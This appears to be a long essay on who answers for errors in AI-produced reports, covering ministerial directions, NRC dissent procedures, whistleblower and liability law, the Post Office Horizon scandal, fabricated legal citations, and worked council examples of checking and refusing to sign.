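The top official in a UK government department, usually called the permanent secretary, is also its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for its spending. HM Treasury sets out the rules in its handbook, *Managing Public Money*, which it last revised in April 2026, adding guidance on *Novel, Contentious or Repercussive Spending* (2026).

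The accounting officer has to test significant proposals against four standards. Regularity means the spending has a legal basis and the authority of Parliament and the Treasury, and fits within agreed budgets. Propriety means the proposal meets high standards of public conduct and respects Parliament's control procedures. Value for money means it is better than the alternatives, including doing nothing, for the public purse as a whole, not just the department. Feasibility means the department can carry it out accurately, sustainably and on time. The Institute for Government, a think tank, dates the value-for-money test to the 1990s and the feasibility test to 2011.

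An accounting officer who thinks a proposal fails a test must raise the problem with the minister. If the minister wants to go ahead anyway, the officer asks for a formal written direction. The officer then carries out the policy, and the minister bears responsibility for the decision. The officer also sends the papers to the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office. The Comptroller normally alerts the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who question officials about spending.

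Since 2011, the government's default has been to publish these directions, which it lists under *Ministerial Directions*. If a direction has to stay confidential, the accounting officer shares it with the chairs of the Public Accounts Committee and the relevant departmental committee. According to a Treasury answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the chairs also learn why it is confidential and when the department expects to publish it.

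An elected minister can therefore insist on a policy that an unelected official thinks is poor value, but must do so in a written direction, which is usually made public. Peter Riddell, then chief executive of the Institute for Government, told Civil Service World that "a long period of vigorous argument" comes first. Ministers usually choose another option when officials warn them of problems, according to the Institute for Government (2021). A count of directions therefore leaves out the cases in which the rule may have done the most good.

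In 2020 ministers issued 19 directions, compared with an average of fewer than three a year over the previous decade. Most came from the business secretary, as Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* (2021) reported. They included six published in June, in which Alok Sharma overrode officials' concerns about the value for money of Covid support schemes for businesses. Officials could hardly establish in a few weeks that the schemes were good value, and a minister could reasonably fear that letting firms collapse would cost more, so the directions don't show that he was reckless. They allowed him to go ahead without waiting, and without officials having to pretend that the schemes passed the value-for-money test.

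A council that copied this rule for AI-produced reports would have to change it, because the four tests concern whether to spend money, while a signer has to ask whether a statement has an adequate basis. A direction about the damp ranking should therefore identify the version of the ranking, the statement that nobody will certify, and the checks that nobody has made.

The direction should also be to use the ranking, never to certify it. A permanent secretary can spend money on a minister's orders without claiming that the spending is wise. But an official who is ordered to sign a statement that the ranking is accurate has to claim something she doesn't know. The director can instead order her to send the ranking to the committee marked as uncertified.

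A junior analyst also has less power than an accounting officer, so the direction should come from someone above the manager whose deadline is at risk. The committee should get the direction and the refusal with the report, before it votes. MPs can usefully examine spending months afterwards, but a review that late would come after the council had moved the families. A private firm doesn't report to Parliament, so it should give both documents to the client or to the board's audit committee.

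### Differing opinions at the US nuclear regulator

A written direction establishes who is responsible for going ahead, but not whether the objection was right. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power, does more to find that out. Its staff can object to a draft through the non-concurrence process, or file a differing professional opinion against a position the agency has already adopted. They can take the same objection through both.

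In its directive on non-concurrence, the NRC (2020) told objectors to put their reasons and proposed alternatives on a form. The objector and a coordinator then agreed on a summary of the issues. The form went back to everyone who had to approve the draft, along with management's response if the objector wanted one in writing. People who had already approved the draft could change their minds. Except in rare circumstances, nobody could sign the document until a manager, normally senior to the signer, had evaluated the objection. Objectors had to keep doing their assigned work on the document, and managers were not to hold them accountable for the delay.

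Staff could also ask to come off the list of approvers. Their supervisor had to tell the signer about the disagreement, but the agency removed the employees' names from the official copy. This lets employees avoid a fight, but it is a poor model for AI-produced reports because later readers can't see that anyone declined to approve the document.

For differing professional opinions, the NRC (2023) normally set up a three-person panel, with one member chosen from a list that the objector could supply. The chair was a senior person, normally from another office. The panel was not supposed to consider the objector's motives or qualifications. Its report didn't bind the deciding manager, who had to give reasons that an independent reader could follow. NRC employees could then appeal to the agency's top executive.

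Both procedures were slow. The NRC's goal for a differing professional opinion was 135 business days, or more than six months, with another 77 for an appeal. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that promotes advanced nuclear energy, recommended that the agency keep scaling its response to the safety significance of each issue. In March 2026 the NRC revised both procedures, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). The agency now aims to finish a non-concurrence, which used to take 59 business days, in 11 to 15, and a differing professional opinion in 11 to 21. Staff screen each case for its importance to safety, and those assigned to it work on nothing else until it is finished.

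Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, said the reviews would be just as thorough. The evidence so far comes from two trial runs, both of non-concurrences, which averaged 7.5 business days.

Screening is risky because someone has to judge how serious an objection is before anyone has examined it. If that person underestimates a serious objection, it gets a quick look when it needed a panel. Taking people off their other work is easier to recommend, because the agency handles about ten cases a year or fewer and so loses little staff time.

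### Junior lawyers and arguable questions

Model Rule 5.2 of the American Bar Association covers junior lawyers who disagree with a supervisor about a professional duty. The Model Rules bind lawyers only in states that have adopted them, and most states have adopted some version of this one. Under the rule, juniors remain bound by their professional duties even when they act on someone else's orders, but they commit no violation if they follow a supervisor's "reasonable resolution of an arguable question of professional duty".

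Suppose a junior lawyer thinks the firm should tell a client that a language model drafted part of a brief, and the partner thinks the client's general consent to the firm's software is enough. If the state's rules leave room for both views, the junior can do as the partner says. But if the junior has searched for a case cited in the brief and found that it doesn't exist, there is nothing to argue about, and both are responsible if they file the brief anyway.

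A written direction protects an accounting officer even if the minister's decision was foolish, but a junior lawyer is protected only if the partner's answer was reasonable, and a disciplinary body may judge that years later. The junior therefore has less certainty but a better reason to think about the answer. The rule doesn't require anything in writing, so a careful junior will send the partner an email recording the question and the answer.

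### When an order is not enough

A superior's order should not be enough to make someone sign a statement they believe is false or certify a check they haven't made. A superior can take responsibility for a decision, but the signer would still be lying.

Betty Vinson was an accountant at WorldCom, where she took part in the fraud that helped bring about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Her superiors told her to make false entries that raised the company's reported profits. According to Susan Pulliam's 2003 account in the Wall Street Journal, Vinson and a colleague planned to resign, but the chief financial officer persuaded them to stay and said he would take responsibility. She kept making the entries, later pleaded guilty, and in 2005 was sentenced to five months in prison.

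An order also doesn't settle a refusal if the act is illegal or if the law reserves the judgment to the signer. An employer can't order an engineer to seal plans that the engineer doesn't think are safe. The employer can hire another engineer to seal them, but that engineer must take responsible charge of the work.

A refusal is harder to handle when it concerns danger to other people. The director can accept the risk that the council will waste money, but has much less right to accept the risk that a child will spend the winter in a mouldy bedroom. If the official has good reason to think that using the ranking could seriously hurt someone, she should be able to take the matter to the chief executive or a regulator, even after a written direction.

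### Why people don't use the power they have

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded, killing 11 people. Transocean, which owned the rig, already allowed anyone on board to stop unsafe work. Federal investigators concluded in 2011 that the crew's failure to stop work after several warnings had contributed to the blowout.

Fear of reprisal may have been part of the reason. *Deep Water* (2011), the presidential commission's report, describes a survey that Transocean commissioned a few weeks before the disaster. About 46% of the crew members surveyed thought some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

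But fear doesn't easily explain the most important missed chance. That evening the crew tested whether cement had sealed the well. The pressure in the drill pipe should have stayed at zero after they released it, but it rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch. Someone attributed this to a "bladder effect", an explanation the commission rejected. The crew repeated the test on a different pipe, got a better reading and carried on. Neither the regulations nor industry standards explained how to interpret the test. The people who accepted the result seem to have believed that the well was sealed. Protection from reprisal wouldn't have changed their minds, but a written rule about which readings meant "stop" might have. A council can set a similar rule by deciding in advance how many errors in a sample will hold up a report.

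The well was also weeks behind schedule and far over budget. The commission listed several decisions that added risk and probably saved time, but it didn't claim that anyone had deliberately traded safety for money. Cost can discourage people from stopping work even when nobody mentions it. Weber and colleagues described the problem in the title of their 2018 study of stop-work decisions, *"We can stop work, but then nothing gets done"*. A manager can reduce this pressure by extending the signer's other deadlines after a refusal.

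Some people defer to authority. In a 1966 experiment by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues, an unknown "doctor" telephoned 22 hospital nurses and ordered twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. All but one set out to give it before the researchers stopped them. When Rank and Jacobson ran a similar experiment in 1977 with a drug the nurses knew, and let them consult colleagues, only two of 18 were prepared to give the overdose. Both experiments were small and old, and the second changed two things at once. Still, they suggest that a signer is more likely to resist a bad order if she understands the subject and has someone to ask.

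Office workers keep quiet for similarly mixed reasons. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees, mostly in professional and service firms, and 85% recalled at least one important concern they felt unable to raise with a boss. They mentioned fear of looking like a troublemaker, and the belief that speaking up would make no difference, at least as often as fear of punishment. Banning retaliation isn't enough to reassure people who expect to be ignored. Seeing a colleague's refusal lead to a correction would probably encourage them most.

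### Protection against reprisal

Good procedures alone don't make people feel safe. In 2018 Renee Pedersen, who had managed the NRC's two procedures for years, completed a 100-page internal study of reprisal against staff who raised concerns. Lochbaum (2018) wrote about it in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group often critical of the agency. The NRC cited the study as one reason for revising both directives, and Congress required the agency to report on what it had done about the study's recommendations.

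A worker who is penalized after refusing work usually has to show why the employer acted, and the rules on proof vary considerably. Under section 11(c), the US law in the Whirlpool case, a worker has 30 days to complain and can't bring their own lawsuit. The Labor Department must show that the employer wouldn't have acted as it did without the protected complaint or refusal.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gives stronger protection to people who report fraud at listed companies. Trevor Murray, an analyst at the bank UBS, had to certify that his published research reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant it, and UBS dismissed him in 2012. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held unanimously that he had to prove that his report contributed to the dismissal, but not that the bank meant to retaliate. UBS then had to show by clear and convincing evidence that it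 would have dismissed him anyway. In 2025 an appeals court set aside the jury's verdict in his favour because of how the trial judge had explained "contributed".

European workers have less to prove when they claim retaliation. Under the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, if someone makes a protected report and then suffers harm at work, the harm is presumed to be retaliation unless the employer can justify what it did. In Great Britain, an employer accused of mistreating a whistleblower who still works there has to show why it acted as it did.

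The usual remedies are reinstatement, lost pay and compensation, but they can come very late, as Murray's case shows. An organisation can act sooner by requiring a manager outside the signer's department to approve any disciplinary action or poor appraisal in the year after a refusal.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most computationally demanding models. They may report a problem to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct it. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as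 a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

If an employee shows that a report contributed to a reprisal, the burden of proof shifts to the developer, as under Sarbanes-Oxley. Courts can order the developer to stop the reprisal and to pay a successful employee's legal fees. The largest developers must have an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

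SB 53 protects an employee's reports but not her refusal to sign. It doesn't protect a tester who declines, without saying why, to certify a model's safety evaluation, but it may protect her if she tells her manager that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who refuses to take part in breaking the law. Because SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, the older law should cover a tester who refuses to sign one. Neither law gives her a general right to go to the press.

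SB 53 doesn't require staff to complain internally before they go to the authorities. Most disputes over a signature should still start inside the organisation, where someone can correct the report quickly. Going outside first makes sense if the danger is immediate, if the complaint is about the people who would hear it, or if they might destroy the evidence.

### A report due in 48 hours

At ten on Monday morning, a council analyst receives a report due to go to the housing committee at ten on Wednesday. The committee will vote on whether to buy 600 new boilers at £3,000 each. An AI system has calculated that tenants in 200 pilot flats saved an average of £270 a year, and the analyst's manager wants her to certify that figure. She confirms the prices and asks the heating contractor for the meter readings that the saving is based on. The contractor can't say when it will send them.

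At noon she writes to her manager that she won't certify the £270, that the readings would settle it, and that she will sign for the prices. The manager holds the report and warns the committee's clerk. By two o'clock they have saved the draft, the data file, the AI system's instructions and its log. The director asks a heating engineer from another department for a second opinion and promises a decision by four on Tuesday, which leaves 18 hours for changes.

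Suppose the readings arrive on Tuesday morning. The engineer finds that 20 flats have no reading from after the new boiler went in, and that the AI system counted their heating as free. In the other 180, the average yearly bill fell from £900 to £700. The system had therefore calculated

> 900 − (180 × 700 + 20 × 0) / 200 = 270

If the 20 flats are like the rest, the real saving is £200. A boiler then takes 15 years to pay for itself instead of 11, and 15 years is about as long as it will last. The analyst corrects the figure, rechecks everything that depends on it, and signs at five o'clock for the 180 flats with full readings. The director records that she was right to refuse.

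Now suppose the contractor can't send the readings until the following week, and the engineer says only that £270 is possible but higher than he would expect. The contractor's price expires at noon on Wednesday, and it refuses to extend the offer. At four on Tuesday the director writes:

> I have read the analyst's refusal. Nobody has checked the £270 saving against the meter readings, which we expect next week. Because the price expires on Wednesday, I direct that the report go to the committee with this figure marked as unverified. I take responsibility for that decision. I have attached the refusal and the engineer's opinion, and will send the committee the checked figure as soon as we have it.

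The analyst sends out the report, as directed, and signs only for the prices. On Wednesday the members read both documents and can still vote against the purchase or let the offer lapse. If they buy the boilers and the readings later show a saving of £200, they should ask the director, not the analyst, why the report went out.

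## Deciding who is responsible after an error

The boiler case is easy to judge because the director wrote down what nobody had checked and took responsibility for going ahead. Most errors are discovered without a document like that, so an investigator will be inclined to start with the person who signed the report.

That person certified the work but doesn't necessarily deserve the blame, which usually depends on two conditions, knowledge and control.

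Few signers know that a figure is wrong when they sign, so the knowledge condition usually depends on whether a check available to them would have exposed the error. The control condition depends on whether they could have corrected the work, delayed it or withheld their name. A signer can easily meet one condition without the other. An analyst who spots a mistake an hour after her manager has published the report has knowledge but no control. A director who sees only a one-page summary of each report can stop any of them but knows very little about what they contain.

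### Nobody answers, or the wrong person does

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper about machines that learn. People traditionally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because one of them can predict what it will do. Matthias argued that this reasoning fails once a machine changes its behaviour through experience, because then neither can predict it. He thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody could fairly be held responsible for some of the harm they do.

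Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite failure in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in an automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control panel light went out when the system signaled a valve to close, so the operators thought the valve had closed. It had stuck open, and many people blamed the operators.

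An organisation that tries to close a responsibility gap, where nobody answers for the harm, can easily create a moral crumple zone, where the wrong person does. It may add a signature line for its AI system's work but give the signer no records and no power to stop anything. The organisation can then name someone as responsible, but nobody has any more knowledge or control than before.

Matthias's responsibility gap may also be smaller than he thought. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that public bodies lose track of responsibility because of how people design the institution and its technology, and that AI doesn't make this inevitable. Even if nobody could have predicted that a system would misjudge one particular flat, somebody decided to use it for moving families and somebody decided how much testing was enough.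 An investigator can examine both decisions. A gap remains only where everyone involved decided sensibly and the harm happened anyway.

### Agreeing to sign without the means to check

A signer who had no way to find an error fails the knowledge condition. The usual argument for still holding her responsible is that she could have declined to sign. A driver who falls asleep at the wheel can't steer, but we blame him because he chose to set off exhausted. The philosopher Holly Smith's 1983 paper *Culpable Ignorance* discusses cases in which an earlier choice leaves someone unable to know what they later need to know. An official who certifies figures she has no means of checking has made a choice like that.

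The reply is right about many signers, but it applies to the official only if she realised, or could have realised, that she couldn't check the repair times, she could have refused to sign and borne the consequences, and she claimed more than she knew. If she wrote that nobody had verified the times, she misled no one and isn't to blame if a reader relied on them anyway.

Even when the reply succeeds, it makes her responsible mainly for giving a false assurance. The person who refused her the records and demanded her signature made a worse choice, often with more information. An investigator who concludes only that she should have refused fails to hold that person responsible.

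### Signing for the Post Office's accounts

The subpostmasters who ran Britain's local post offices had to sign for figures from a computer system they couldn't examine. Most were self-employed. From about 2000 they kept their accounts on Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied and ran for the Post Office.

At the end of each accounting period, a subpostmaster counted the branch's cash and stock and entered the totals. Horizon compared them with the totals implied by its record of transactions. If the count was lower, the difference was a shortfall. The subpostmaster then had to sign a statement confirming the branch's cash and stock, and couldn't keep trading normally without completing it.

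The standard contract made subpostmasters liable for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error, but in practice the Post Office demanded that they make good any shortfall. In 2019 the High Court found that the Horizon accounting system had no button for disputing a figure. Subpostmasters could pay or agree to owe the money, and ring a helpline. Some who couldn't pay reported cash they didn't have so that the account would balance, and then signed it, which could be the crime of false accounting.

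Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, was charged with stealing £36,000. She pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid prison. The Post Office's own investigator had found no evidence of theft, and the Post Office wouldn't accept a plea that blamed the computer. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021, along with 38 others.

The public inquiry into the Post Office scandal, led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. The volume covers the human cost and compensation. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system* reports that about 1,000 people were prosecuted, that only 50 to 60 of them escaped conviction, and that about 236 went to prison. At least 59 people contemplated suicide, ten of whom attempted it, and more than 13 may have killed themselves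 because of the scandal, according to the BBC's *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims*.

Williams found that Fujitsu employees knew the system had "bugs, errors and defects", and that people at the Post Office should have known. He wrote that the Post Office had nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame* explains that he otherwise postponed assigning blame. A year later, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry had still announced only the first volume on its website.

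The two conditions show why it was wrong to blame the subpostmasters. They couldn't see the code or the full transaction data, and in December 2019 the High Court found that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. So a subpostmaster had no way to find out why the money was missing. Subpostmasters also had little control, because refusing to sign could mean losing the business, and this weakens the argument that they should never have signed. Those who entered false cash figures knew the figures were false, which is the hardest part of the case. But the prosecutors treated a signature made under pressure as evidence that the signer had caused the loss, which it couldn't show.

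Each subpostmaster could see only one branch, and many thought they were the only one with a problem. A few unexplained shortfalls might be theft or carelessness, but hundreds of them in branches with the same software are a reason to examine the software. Only Fujitsu and the Post Office could see all the branches and count the shortfalls.

The people at the centre have been much slower to answer for it. By May 2026 the police had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. They hoped to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, but warned of a delay of up to five years unless they could almost double their team. The scandal therefore contains both failures. While the subpostmasters were being blamed, nobody had much reason to ask who else deserved blame.

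Horizon was conventional accounting software, not AI, so the case is no evidence of how often AI systems make mistakes. But the Post Office required signatures from people who couldn't examine the figures, presumed that the computer was right, and used the signatures against them when something went wrong. An organisation could do the same with an AI system. The signer might find it even harder to prove her innocence, since engineers can often reproduce a bug in ordinary software, while a language model may never repeat the same mistake.

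### Lawyers who could have looked it up

In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), by contrast, a case in the High Court of England and Wales, the signers could easily have found the errors. A junior barrister acting for a homeless man cited five nonexistent cases in a claim against the London borough of Haringey. When the council's lawyers asked for copies, the law centre that had instructed her dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". The barrister denied using AI to write the document. The court didn't believe her account of where the cases came from, and pointed out that she could have searched the National Archives' free website of judgments or gone to a law library.

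The court heard it together with a second case, a claim for £89 million against Qatar National Bank. Of the 45 cases a solicitor cited there, 18 were fictitious, including one that bore the name of the judge handling the claim. The solicitor's client had done the research with AI tools, and the solicitor hadn't checked it.

All of these lawyers could have met the knowledge condition in an afternoon, but the judges distinguished between them. Contempt of court requires more than carelessness. The judges held that the barrister's conduct reached the threshold for contempt proceedings because she had either cited the fake cases deliberately or untruthfully denied using AI. The solicitor in the bank case hadn't known that his citations were false, so his conduct didn't reach that threshold. He had still failed to make a basic check, and the court referred him to his regulator. It also referred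 the barrister and the law centre's solicitor to theirs.

The court decided not to start contempt proceedings against the barrister. One reason was that she was very junior and apparently working beyond her competence. This raised questions about who had trained and supervised her and who had given her the work, and a contempt hearing would have been a poor place to answer them. She remained answerable for the citations, but the judges didn't assume that she was the only person at fault.

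The court also said that guidance on AI had existed for some time and clearly wasn't enough, so heads of chambers and managing partners had to take practical measures to make sure that everyone who provides legal services understands their duties. In future hearings of this kind, the court will ask whether those leaders have done so, and only emailing round a policy may not be enough.

### Three places to put liability

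A court can require someone to pay without deciding that they deserve blame. In English and American law, for example, an employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work, even if it chose and trained them with care. An injured person can therefore be compensated even if nobody deserves the blame. But somebody still has to decide whether the person who signed, the organisation that used the system or the company that developed it should pay.

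Part of the case for individual liability is also the reason for requiring a signature. A surveyor who could lose her licence will probably open the file before signing. Personal liability also gives her a strong reply to a manager who wants a signature by five o'clock.

But an individual usually can't pay for serious harm, and the threat of being held responsible is useless if she can't act on it. Holding individuals responsible may also upset the traditional arrangement that Schmitz and Bryson explain, in which officials accept narrow discretion and in return carry little blame for decisions that follow the rules. An official who has to quickly approve an AI system's decisions loses that discretion and also takes the blame. The best people may then refuse the job, leaving it to those who read less carefully before signing.

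The deploying organisation chose the system, decided what to use it for and set the signer's deadline. It benefits if the system saves money, and it can buy insurance. It can also correct causes of error that a signer can't, by hiring another reviewer or halving a quota. The main argument against relying on its liability alone is that shareholders or taxpayers pay the damages, and the manager who set the quota may have changed jobs before anyone makes a claim.

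A developer is the only party that can fix a fault for every user, and it may be the only one to notice a pattern, as Fujitsu was in a position to do. If it never has to pay, it can profit from a system that its customers' staff are supposed to correct by hand. But it can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model. If a council buys software to summarise letters and uses it to rank flats by damp, the developer can fairly object to paying for any errors in the ranking.

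The EU's revised Product Liability Directive places some responsibility on the developer. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person who suffers injury or property damage from a defective product can claim against the manufacturer without proving negligence, and someone else's mistake doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to that person. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help a council that overpaid a contractor because of a wrong average.

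For most AI-produced work, the deploying organisation should probably pay the injured person first and then be able to recover the money from the developer if the system was defective. Personal penalties should be reserved for signers who certified something they knew to be false or skipped a check they could have made, and for managers who made checking impossible. The weakness of this arrangement is that recovering money from the developer can be hard. A small clinic has little power to negotiate with a large software company, whose contract may cap what it owes. The developer may also argue that the clinic's staff should have caught the mistake.

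### California's rule on blaming the clinician

A 2025 California law, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (analysed in Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 316*, 2025). In effect, the law, which has been in force since 1 January 2026, stops companies from pleading a responsibility gap.

AB 2575, the bill on overriding AI that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2026, would have barred a second defence. Under its final text, anyone who "developed, modified, selected, or deployed" a clinical decision support system could not have argued that a health worker's failure to override the system's output was a superseding cause. A superseding cause is an event that comes between the original wrongdoing and the harm and is so unusual that the original wrongdoer is no longer liable. The bill would therefore have prevented them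 from using the worker as a moral crumple zone to escape liability entirely.

Suppose a hospital's system wrongly rates a patient's risk of sepsis as low. A nurse with too many patients accepts the rating, and the patient loses a leg. If the developer persuades the court that the nurse's failure to override the rating was a superseding cause, the developer owes the patient nothing. Under AB 2575, the developer could still have asked the jury to find the nurse partly at fault, because the bill still allowed evidence of other people's fault. The jury might have put 50% of the fault on the developer, 40% on the hospital for understaffing the ward and 10% on the nurse.

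The defence might well have failed without the bill. In California, a later mistake by someone else normally breaks the chain of causation only if it was highly unusual, and the experiments on doctors and radiologists suggest that accepting wrong AI advice is common. A developer that has read them can hardly argue that such a mistake is highly unusual. But an injured patient might have to spend years and a lot of money proving this, so a clear rule would still have been useful.

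A coalition of physicians' groups, hospitals and health plans opposed the bill, writing in the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) that health professionals "retain full oversight and responsibility". If that is true, it seems odd to stop a developer from saying so in court. A doctor who examines the patient may also be much better able than a programmer to spot an absurd recommendation. This is a good argument for letting a jury consider what the doctor did, which the bill allowed, but it doesn't show that the developer should pay nothing. Full oversight is also hard to attribute to a nurse who has half a minute and can't see how the system produced its rating.

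The legislature weakened the clause as the bill progressed. The final version added an exemption, absent from the June version, for malpractice suits against individual licensed clinicians. It also let defendants show that they had taken reasonable precautions, including giving the hospital clear warnings about the system's limits. A developer could therefore have shown the jury a page telling the hospital to check every output, even if the nurse had never seen the page.

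Holland & Knight report that the reasons for the veto concerned the bill's protection against retaliation, so a new bill could revive this clause. For now, a company in California can still try to blame the person who was supposed to watch the machine, although it can't blame the machine itself.

### How responsible the overseers feel

The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues suggests that an overseer's own sense of guilt is not a good guide to how much blame she deserves. The researchers recruited people online, showed them 40-second flight videos and gave them up to seven seconds to respond when the drone got into trouble. For some of these overseers, an AI system limited the actions they could take.

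After the unavoidable crash in the last round, people rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that they had been responsible for it. Those who had only one option felt less responsible than the rest. They also rated their own knowledge and causal role lower, which fits the two conditions for blame.

People with six options had no more real control over that crash than people with one, yet they felt more responsible, apparently because they seemed to have more choice. An investigator should therefore be cautious when a signer says "it was my fault". She may feel responsible because her screen offered several buttons, even though none of them would have helped.

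In the experiment's earlier rounds, cutting the options from six to four or two didn't measurably improve people's decisions. The only restriction that helped left the human no real choice, and in that case it is hard to see what purpose the human served.

The evidence on how people judged the AI is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, ratings of the AI's responsibility didn't differ between groups, but the detailed results include a significant difference between people with one option and people with six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't change. The participants weren't trained overseers, the drone was simulated, and nobody lost anything when it crashed. The experiment measured how responsible people felt, not how much a court, an employer or the public would blame them.

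### Questions for an inquiry

An investigator already knows where the error is, which makes it look easier to find than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was. It helps to ask about the work before asking about the signer, in this order:

These questions help decide who is responsible after an error. Could anyone have found the error before it did harm, and by what check? Who was in a position to make that check? Did they have the time, the records and the skill, and did anyone tell them it was their job? Did anyone raise a concern, with whom, and what happened next? Who chose to proceed, and what did they know at the time?

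The answer to the first question needs to name a specific check, such as opening the certificate, rather than just "being more careful". If no reasonable check would have found the error, the investigator should look at who decided to use the system and what tests they had seen.

To answer the third question, the investigator can give several colleagues with similar training the same documents and the same amount of time, mixing the documents in with other work and not hinting at where the problem is. If they miss it too, carelessness is a poor explanation for the signer's error. The investigator should answer the fourth question from emails and refusal forms wherever possible, because after an accident people remember their doubts as stronger than they were.

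The answer to the fifth question may be someone who never signed anything, such as the person who bought the system, the one who set the deadline or the one who ignored a complaint.

### One misread certificate

Landlords in Great Britain must have the gas appliances in their properties checked every year. Suppose an AI system reads 600 scanned gas certificates for the council and lists the flats they cover. An engineer visited Flat 16 twice and left two certificates. The system misreads one as being for Flat 18, which the engineer couldn't check because nobody answered the door. The council official signs a report saying all 600 flats have a current certificate, and the council cancels its follow-up visits. In January the boiler in Flat 18 leaks carbon monoxide, and the tenant spends a week in hospital.

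The council had a duty to get the boiler checked, so it should compensate the tenant whatever the inquiry finds about its staff. Who deserves blame depends on facts that aren't in the report.

In the first version, the official had all the scans and a week to check them. Opening them all would have taken about ten hours, and the number 16 was easy to read. She opened 40, found no mistakes and stopped, then certified that she had compared every entry with its certificate. There was only a one in 15 chance that the 40 she opened would include the one with the error. She is to blame because she had the time and the records, raised no concern, and made the choice to proceed herself. She would have been to blame even if the boiler had never leaked, though probably nobody would have found out. If she had written that she had checked 40, the director would have known that 560 were unchecked and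 could have kept the visits going.

In the second version, the gas contractor held the scans and wouldn't release them until the following month. The official wrote to the director that she couldn't certify the list, and suggested continuing the visits until the scans arrived. The director issued a written direction to publish the list as unverified, then cancelled the visits to save money. The same check would have found the error, but the official couldn't make it without the scans. She raised the right concern with the right person, who chose to proceed. The director is to blame, because the written direction shows whose decision it was but doesn't justify it. The contractor may deserve some blame too, if it had no good reason to withhold the scans. The inquiry should also ask whether the official knew the visits had been cancelled. If she did, she had reason to fear for the tenants and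 should have gone to the chief executive. If the director told her only that the list was going out, she had done enough.

In the third version, the official compared all 600 entries with the scans. But the supplier's software sharpens blurred images before showing them, and it had turned the 6 into an 8. In 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel discovered a similar fault in some Xerox machines, which were swapping digits in the documents they scanned. The year before the official's check, the council had compared 200 of the software's images with the paper originals and found no differences, so the official had reasonable grounds to rely on them. The supplier had received a complaint about altered digits from another council in the spring, and had neither fixed the fault nor warned its other customers. The supplier is to blame because it knew about the danger and could have removed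 it.

Suppose instead that there had been no complaint, the supplier had tested its software thoroughly, and nobody had ever seen it alter a digit. The official, the director and the supplier all acted reasonably, but the tenant still went to hospital. This is a real responsibility gap, and the council shouldn't fill it by disciplining the official because her name is on the report. It should pay the tenant, try to recover the money from the supplier, and make sure the supplier's other customers hear about the fault, so that somebody will have known about it if it happens again.

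## Finding out whether the arrangement works

In the gas certificate case, the council found out how well its checking worked only after a tenant went to hospital. It could have found out earlier from records that are easy to keep: how long signers spend on each item, how often they change the AI's output, which errors come to light later, and who refuses to sign. Patterns in any of these records can have an innocent explanation or a worrying one.

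| Measure | Innocent reading | Worrying reading | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little time per item | The items are short, or the signer checked them earlier | Nobody is reading them | Time someone who does the check properly, and log whether signers open the sources |
| Few changes | The AI's drafts are good | Signers approve whatever they get | Have someone else check a random sample of the same items |
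| Few errors found later | There were few errors | Nobody looks, or the people harmed don't complain | Recheck signed work at random |
| No refusals | Signers always had an adequate basis | Signers are afraid, or think refusing is pointless | Ask signers to show their basis for a random sample, and survey them anonymously |

The measures are more informative together. When the council official read 200 of the AI system's complaint classifications, she disagreed with nine, or 4.5%. Suppose her colleagues then approve 2,000 more and change four. If the system is still wrong 4.5% of the time, it misclassified about 90 of them, and her colleagues caught four at most. A high rate of changes isn't necessarily reassuring either, since signers may only be correcting punctuation, so the council should count substantive changes separately.

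Refusals need a similar comparison. Suppose the council's staff certified 500 reports last year and never refused. Someone picks 50 at random, asks each signer what they based the certification on, and finds that three had no adequate basis. That suggests staff should have refused about 30 of the 500, though a sample of 50 gives only a rough figure. Staff may have kept quiet for any of the reasons that stop people from using stop-work authority.

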